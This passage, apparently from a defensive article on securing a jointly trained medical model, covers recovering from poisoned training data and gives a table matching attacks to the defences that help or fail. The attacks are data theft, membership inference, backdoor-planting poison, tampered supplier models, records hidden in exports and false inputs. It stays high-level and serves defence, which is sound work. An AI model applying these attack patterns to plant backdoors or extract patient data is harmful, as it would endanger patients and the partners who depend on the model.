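This only works if the partners have kept an old enough copy. When it takes six months to confirm a suspected problem, last month's backup probably contains the same poison. With the ledger, engineers can also remove one supplier's records and keep everyone else's recent data. A rehearsal would show how long retraining takes, how much less accurate the model is when trained on older data, and whether anyone can still run the code. If the partners bought the model from a supplier, they may have nothing to retrain from and would need a replacement.

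### Attacks and defences compared

| Attack | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the merged table, followed by a linkage attack | Fewer and coarser columns, scrubbed notes, access limits; planted records help to trace the leak | Differential privacy during training, which leaves the table unchanged |
| Membership inference or extraction from a finished model | Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$; query limits slow down extraction | File hashes; federated learning alone |
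| Poisoned records that create a backdoor | Filters, if the poison is crude; fixed rules outside the model; a ledger and retraining once someone finds the attack | Hashes computed after the poison arrived; differential privacy at practical settings |
| Poisoned records that expose other patients | Differential privacy; removing duplicates with contradictory labels | Encrypted joint training, which hides the poison |
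| A tampered model from a supplier | Comparison with a trusted original; backdoor scanners, for some triggers; replacing the model | Filters on the partners' own data |
| Records hidden in an exported model | A ban on exports; altering the weights before release, for some methods | Release checks that look for patient codes or rows |
| False scans or bills sent to a model in use | Signing scans inside the scanner; fixed rules and human checks | Every defence that acts only on training |
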